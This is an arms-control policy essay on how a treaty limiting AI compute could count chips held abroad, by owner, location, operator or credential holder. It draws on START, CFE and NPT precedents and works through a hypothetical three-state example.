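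Under a ban on basing abroad, B would lose five-sixths of the chips on its territory, so it would be the ban's strongest opponent. A would need power and buildings for another 2.0 million chips at home. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), securing power and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States. A's companies could avoid the move by selling their chips in B to local companies, unless the treaty also banned transfers, as START did. C would have to move only 0.5 million chips and might accept that to deprive A of its foreign sites.

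Some of A's security officials might support the ban, because building abroad carries risks. Brookings lists theft and sabotage, the host's legal powers, dependence on the host, and physical attack. On 1 March 2026, for example, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. The ban would also make inspections easier to arrange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation inspectors need. In the example, inspectors would need only A's permission to check all its chips.

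If the treaty exempted existing arrangements, A would try to install as many chips as possible in B before signing, then describe new chips there as upgrades. With its 2.0 million chips in B exempt, A could add 1.0 million at home and, unless the exemption had a fixed limit, any number in B. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes how this growth could happen under American export licences. A Gulf data centre that starts with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building. Each step looks minor and complies with the rules, but the site ends up far larger than the one officials assessed. B would favour the exemption because it would make B the best place for A's companies to expand. C would oppose it or demand the same treatment for its own 0.5 million chips.

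A ban on hosting would remove 2.5 million foreign-owned chips from B, but A and C could ship them to a fourth state that had no such ban. B might accept the rule if it feared becoming a target in a war between A and C. B would also need another source of computing power. Scher and colleagues suggest that their proposed coalition could attract members by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, so B could give up the foreign-owned data centres on its territory and still use computers elsewhere.

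### Where chips differ from weapons

There is a good case for counting chips in a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because both are essential inputs that are difficult to make. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds that chips are easier to control than the data and algorithms used in AI because they are physical objects. These arguments don't settle whose total a chip should count toward, which depends partly on how chips differ from stationed weapons. The works named below describe those differences, but the conclusions about which counting rules the differences weaken are inferences.

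#### Use from another country

Neither counting by owner nor counting by location measures how much computing power C has available, because a company in C can use a chip in B remotely. An American tank in Texas, by contrast, is of little use in a battle in Germany. If C's companies rent 1.0 million of A's chips in B, C's total is still 3.5 million by owner and 3.0 million by location, although its companies can now use 4.5 million.

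This difference most weakens rules based on location, which include territorial ceilings, bans on basing abroad and bans on hosting. Those rules made sense for tanks and medium-range missiles because distance limited what the weapons could do. Brookings notes that distance matters for AI services that have to answer users quickly, but much less for training, which is the main activity the draft agreements are meant to limit. If A had to bring its 2.0 million chips home, it could still train almost the same models.

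Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to train large models across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, A could spread its chips over ten countries, stay under the territorial ceiling in each and still use them all for one model. An owner's ceiling would still limit A, because it counts all of A's chips wherever they are.

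*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on how chips are used, but only one would restrict non-parties' access to chips through the cloud.

National law may not reliably fill the gap either. A December 2025 statement published by Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote use of chips. A bill to provide that authority was still moving through Congress at the end of July 2026 (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). BIS issued its own rule on remote access in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reported, but it does not cover data centres in the United States. A treaty that depended on such rules would need to require each party to have them.

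#### Company owners

An owner's ceiling is harder for a government to enforce on AI chips than on tanks, because private companies own most of the chips. A government can order its army to bring 1,000 tanks home. To make a company sell or move its chips, it needs a law that covers the company's property abroad, and it may have to pay compensation.

A state's jurisdiction over its own companies abroad gives it some basis for such laws. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment.

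They then estimated that American law could reach about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. They took an outside estimate that 54 per cent of capacity was in the United States and added 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent. The gap in the invented example, where A's share is 57 per cent by location and 71 per cent by owner, is therefore plausible.

The 76 per cent figure is rough, because it treats investment as a measure of computing capacity and because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment. They also had little public information about Chinese projects, which probably makes the American share too high. They caution that control of a data centre depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments, as well as on a legal claim. A treaty that counted chips against the owner's ceiling would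 therefore need the host to promise not to obstruct the owner's government.

#### Owner, operator and customer

The US Army filled every role for its tanks in Germany, but one company can own a data centre's building while another owns the chips, a third runs the computing service and a fourth uses it. Chavez compares four projects in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, using what companies and governments had disclosed by October 2025. HUMAIN is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

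| Project | Building belongs to | Computing service run by |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle (expected) |
| Amazon and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon (expected) |
| Nvidia and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN (expected) | HUMAIN (expected) |

If a treaty counted chips by operator, three of these projects would count for the United States. If it counted them by the owner of the building, at least two would count for the UAE and one for Saudi Arabia. The chips themselves might belong to a third party.

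Under a preliminary agreement reported in 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42's systems and 400,000 to American companies there. If each recipient owned its chips, counting by owner would add up to 400,000 chips a year to the American total and 100,000 to the Emirati total. Counting them toward the host's ceiling would add all 500,000 to the Emirati total.

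The separation of roles weakens owner's ceilings most, because A can change the owner on paper without changing anything else. It also weakens an exemption for existing arrangements. The British exception in START covered one supplier, one buyer and one missile type, but an exemption for "A's data centres in B" would have to specify which of these roles A's companies must keep.

#### The host's law

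Germany can send inspectors into a commercial data centre, although it cannot send police into the vaults at Büchel to count the American bombs. Brookings notes that foreign governments may be able to force companies on their soil to disclose data or change their operations. Chavez warns that without clear legal arrangements, a host country's sovereignty over the buildings may override American influence over what happens inside them.

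Companies can reduce this risk by contract. Microsoft's agreement with G42 includes financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft can seek remedies outside the Emirati courts. For armed forces, the two governments usually settle such questions by treaty. A contract between companies gives weaker protection than a treaty because it doesn't bind the host's parliament.

A host has more power over foreign-owned chips than over foreign nuclear weapons, which makes a host's ceiling and a host's declaration more practical in a compute agreement. B can count the chips in A's data centres and cut off their electricity if A's companies exceed their permission, whereas New Zealand could not search an American destroyer. But the same power weakens an owner's ceiling, because A would be responsible for chips that B could order shut down or put to another use. A would also find it harder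 to argue that the chips remain entirely its own wherever they are, as NATO argues about the bombs.

#### Civilian uses

Nuclear bombs have no civilian use, so a country that refuses to host them gives up only a military benefit. A country that refuses foreign AI chips might also give up faster services for its hospitals, banks and universities. Civilian uses therefore make a ban on hosting much less attractive, and they mean that countries would give up more under any ceiling.

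The obvious remedy is to exempt civilian chips. The adapted CFE Treaty had a comparable exemption for armoured infantry fighting vehicles held by internal security forces. Under the text published by the OSCE, a state could exclude these vehicles from its count up to whichever limit was greatest: the number these forces held in November 1990, 5 per cent of the state's national ceiling for armoured combat vehicles, or 100. A similar rule with a 5 per cent limit would let A, whose ceiling is 9.0 million chips, exclude 450,000.

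The exemption would be harder to check for chips than for police vehicles, which belong to the police every day and are parked where inspectors can see them. A cluster of chips can analyse medical scans in the morning and help train a banned model in the afternoon, without any visible change. In this respect, chips are more like enriched uranium than bombs, because the NPT allows civilian uranium but inspectors monitor what states do with it.

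#### Rapid obsolescence

A tank or missile can stay in service for decades, but chip designs improve quickly, so the total counted against a ceiling in H100-equivalents can rise even if the number of chips stays the same. Suppose A replaces 1.0 million H100s with 1.0 million newer chips, each four times as powerful. A's total rises from 10.0 million to 13.0 million H100-equivalents, an increase that a ceiling on the number of chips would not capture.

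Progress in software has the opposite effect. Harack and colleagues also assume that better algorithms may let developers do far more with the same computing power. A ceiling of 9.0 million H100-equivalents could then become too strict for A's companies, which want to buy new hardware, and too loose for a government worried about what that much computing power can produce. The parties would have to revise the ceiling far more often than every five years, the interval at which the CFE parties reviewed their treaty.

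Retired chips would also need a rule. The adapted CFE Treaty did not count decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal, up to a limit of 1 per cent of a state's holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. Under the same rule, A could exclude up to 100,000 of its 10.0 million chips at a time. If it retired 2.0 million in a year, it would have to dispose of them in at least 20 batches to keep them all out of the count.

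Obsolescence also weakens temporary allowances, since a "temporary" stay of five years could cover most of a chip's useful life. Its effect on an exemption for existing arrangements depends on the wording. An exemption for only the chips in B at signature would lose its value as those chips aged. If replacements were also exempt, A's exempt computing power could grow with every new generation of chips.

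### What control of a chip could mean

The NPT prohibits the transfer of control over nuclear weapons but does not define control. A compute agreement that used the word would face the same dispute over its meaning. Control of a chip could mean at least three things: physically possessing it, holding the passwords and cryptographic keys that let someone run programs on it, or being able to disable it remotely.

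Suppose a company from A owns 600,000 of the chips in B. A company from B guards and runs the building, a company from C rents all 600,000 chips and holds the only credentials for running programs on them, and A's government can shut the chips off. B has control if control means possession, C has it if control means holding the credentials, and A has it if control means being able to shut the chips off. Each government could deny responsibility by choosing a definition under which another country has control.

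Possessing a chip gives more control over its use than possessing a locked bomb. A thief could probably install a stolen H100 in another server and use it, but would need a code to set off a stolen B61. Brookings notes that H100s are portable enough to smuggle. If B's companies guard the building, B therefore has a stronger claim to control A's chips than Germany has to control the American bombs.

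Credentials are the closest equivalent of launch codes, because they give the power to use the chip. Microsoft has tried to keep this power in its Emirati project. Chavez reports that the company considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design to isolate advanced chips and AI models inside G42's buildings, which resembles the arrangement at Büchel. By the reasoning NATO applies to its bombs, chips in such a vault would stay under American control, while chips that HUMAIN owned and operated would not.

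A remote shut-off resembles Germany's ability to ground its jets, because both can stop use but not start it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement and mentions remote enforcement and "multiparty control" as possible chip features. If multiparty control meant that a chip ran only if both A and B approved, it would come close to the joint decision in President Johnson's test of 1966. A shut-off is weaker, because the chip runs until A objects, and B might finish training a model before A noticed.

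Counting every chip that has a shut-off toward the total of the state that controls the switch would have odd results. If companies from A had made all 14.0 million chips in the example and A's government could disable them, A would be 5.0 million over its ceiling and C's total would be zero. A would oppose the rule because of the ceiling, but C would have a more serious objection, since its rival could turn off its computers.

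A shut-off would also have to withstand tampering by a capable state. Scher and Thiergart warn that chips that report their own location would depend on a secret key, and that anyone who extracted it could fake the location. A shut-off that relied on a similar key could fail the same way. The early locks on American bombs in Europe were also easy to bypass.

Control of a chip can also pass to someone else without the chip moving. Handing an American bomb to a Belgian crew requires opening a vault and loading an aircraft, but a company could give its credentials to a foreign customer in seconds. Inspectors would count the same number of chips in the same racks before and after, so they would need the data centre's access records to detect the change. Chavez says American licences for Gulf chips were expected to require such records, along with audits and American inspection rights. If a treaty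 counted chips by who held the credentials, C would want the same access to A's records, and A's companies would probably resist opening them to a rival.
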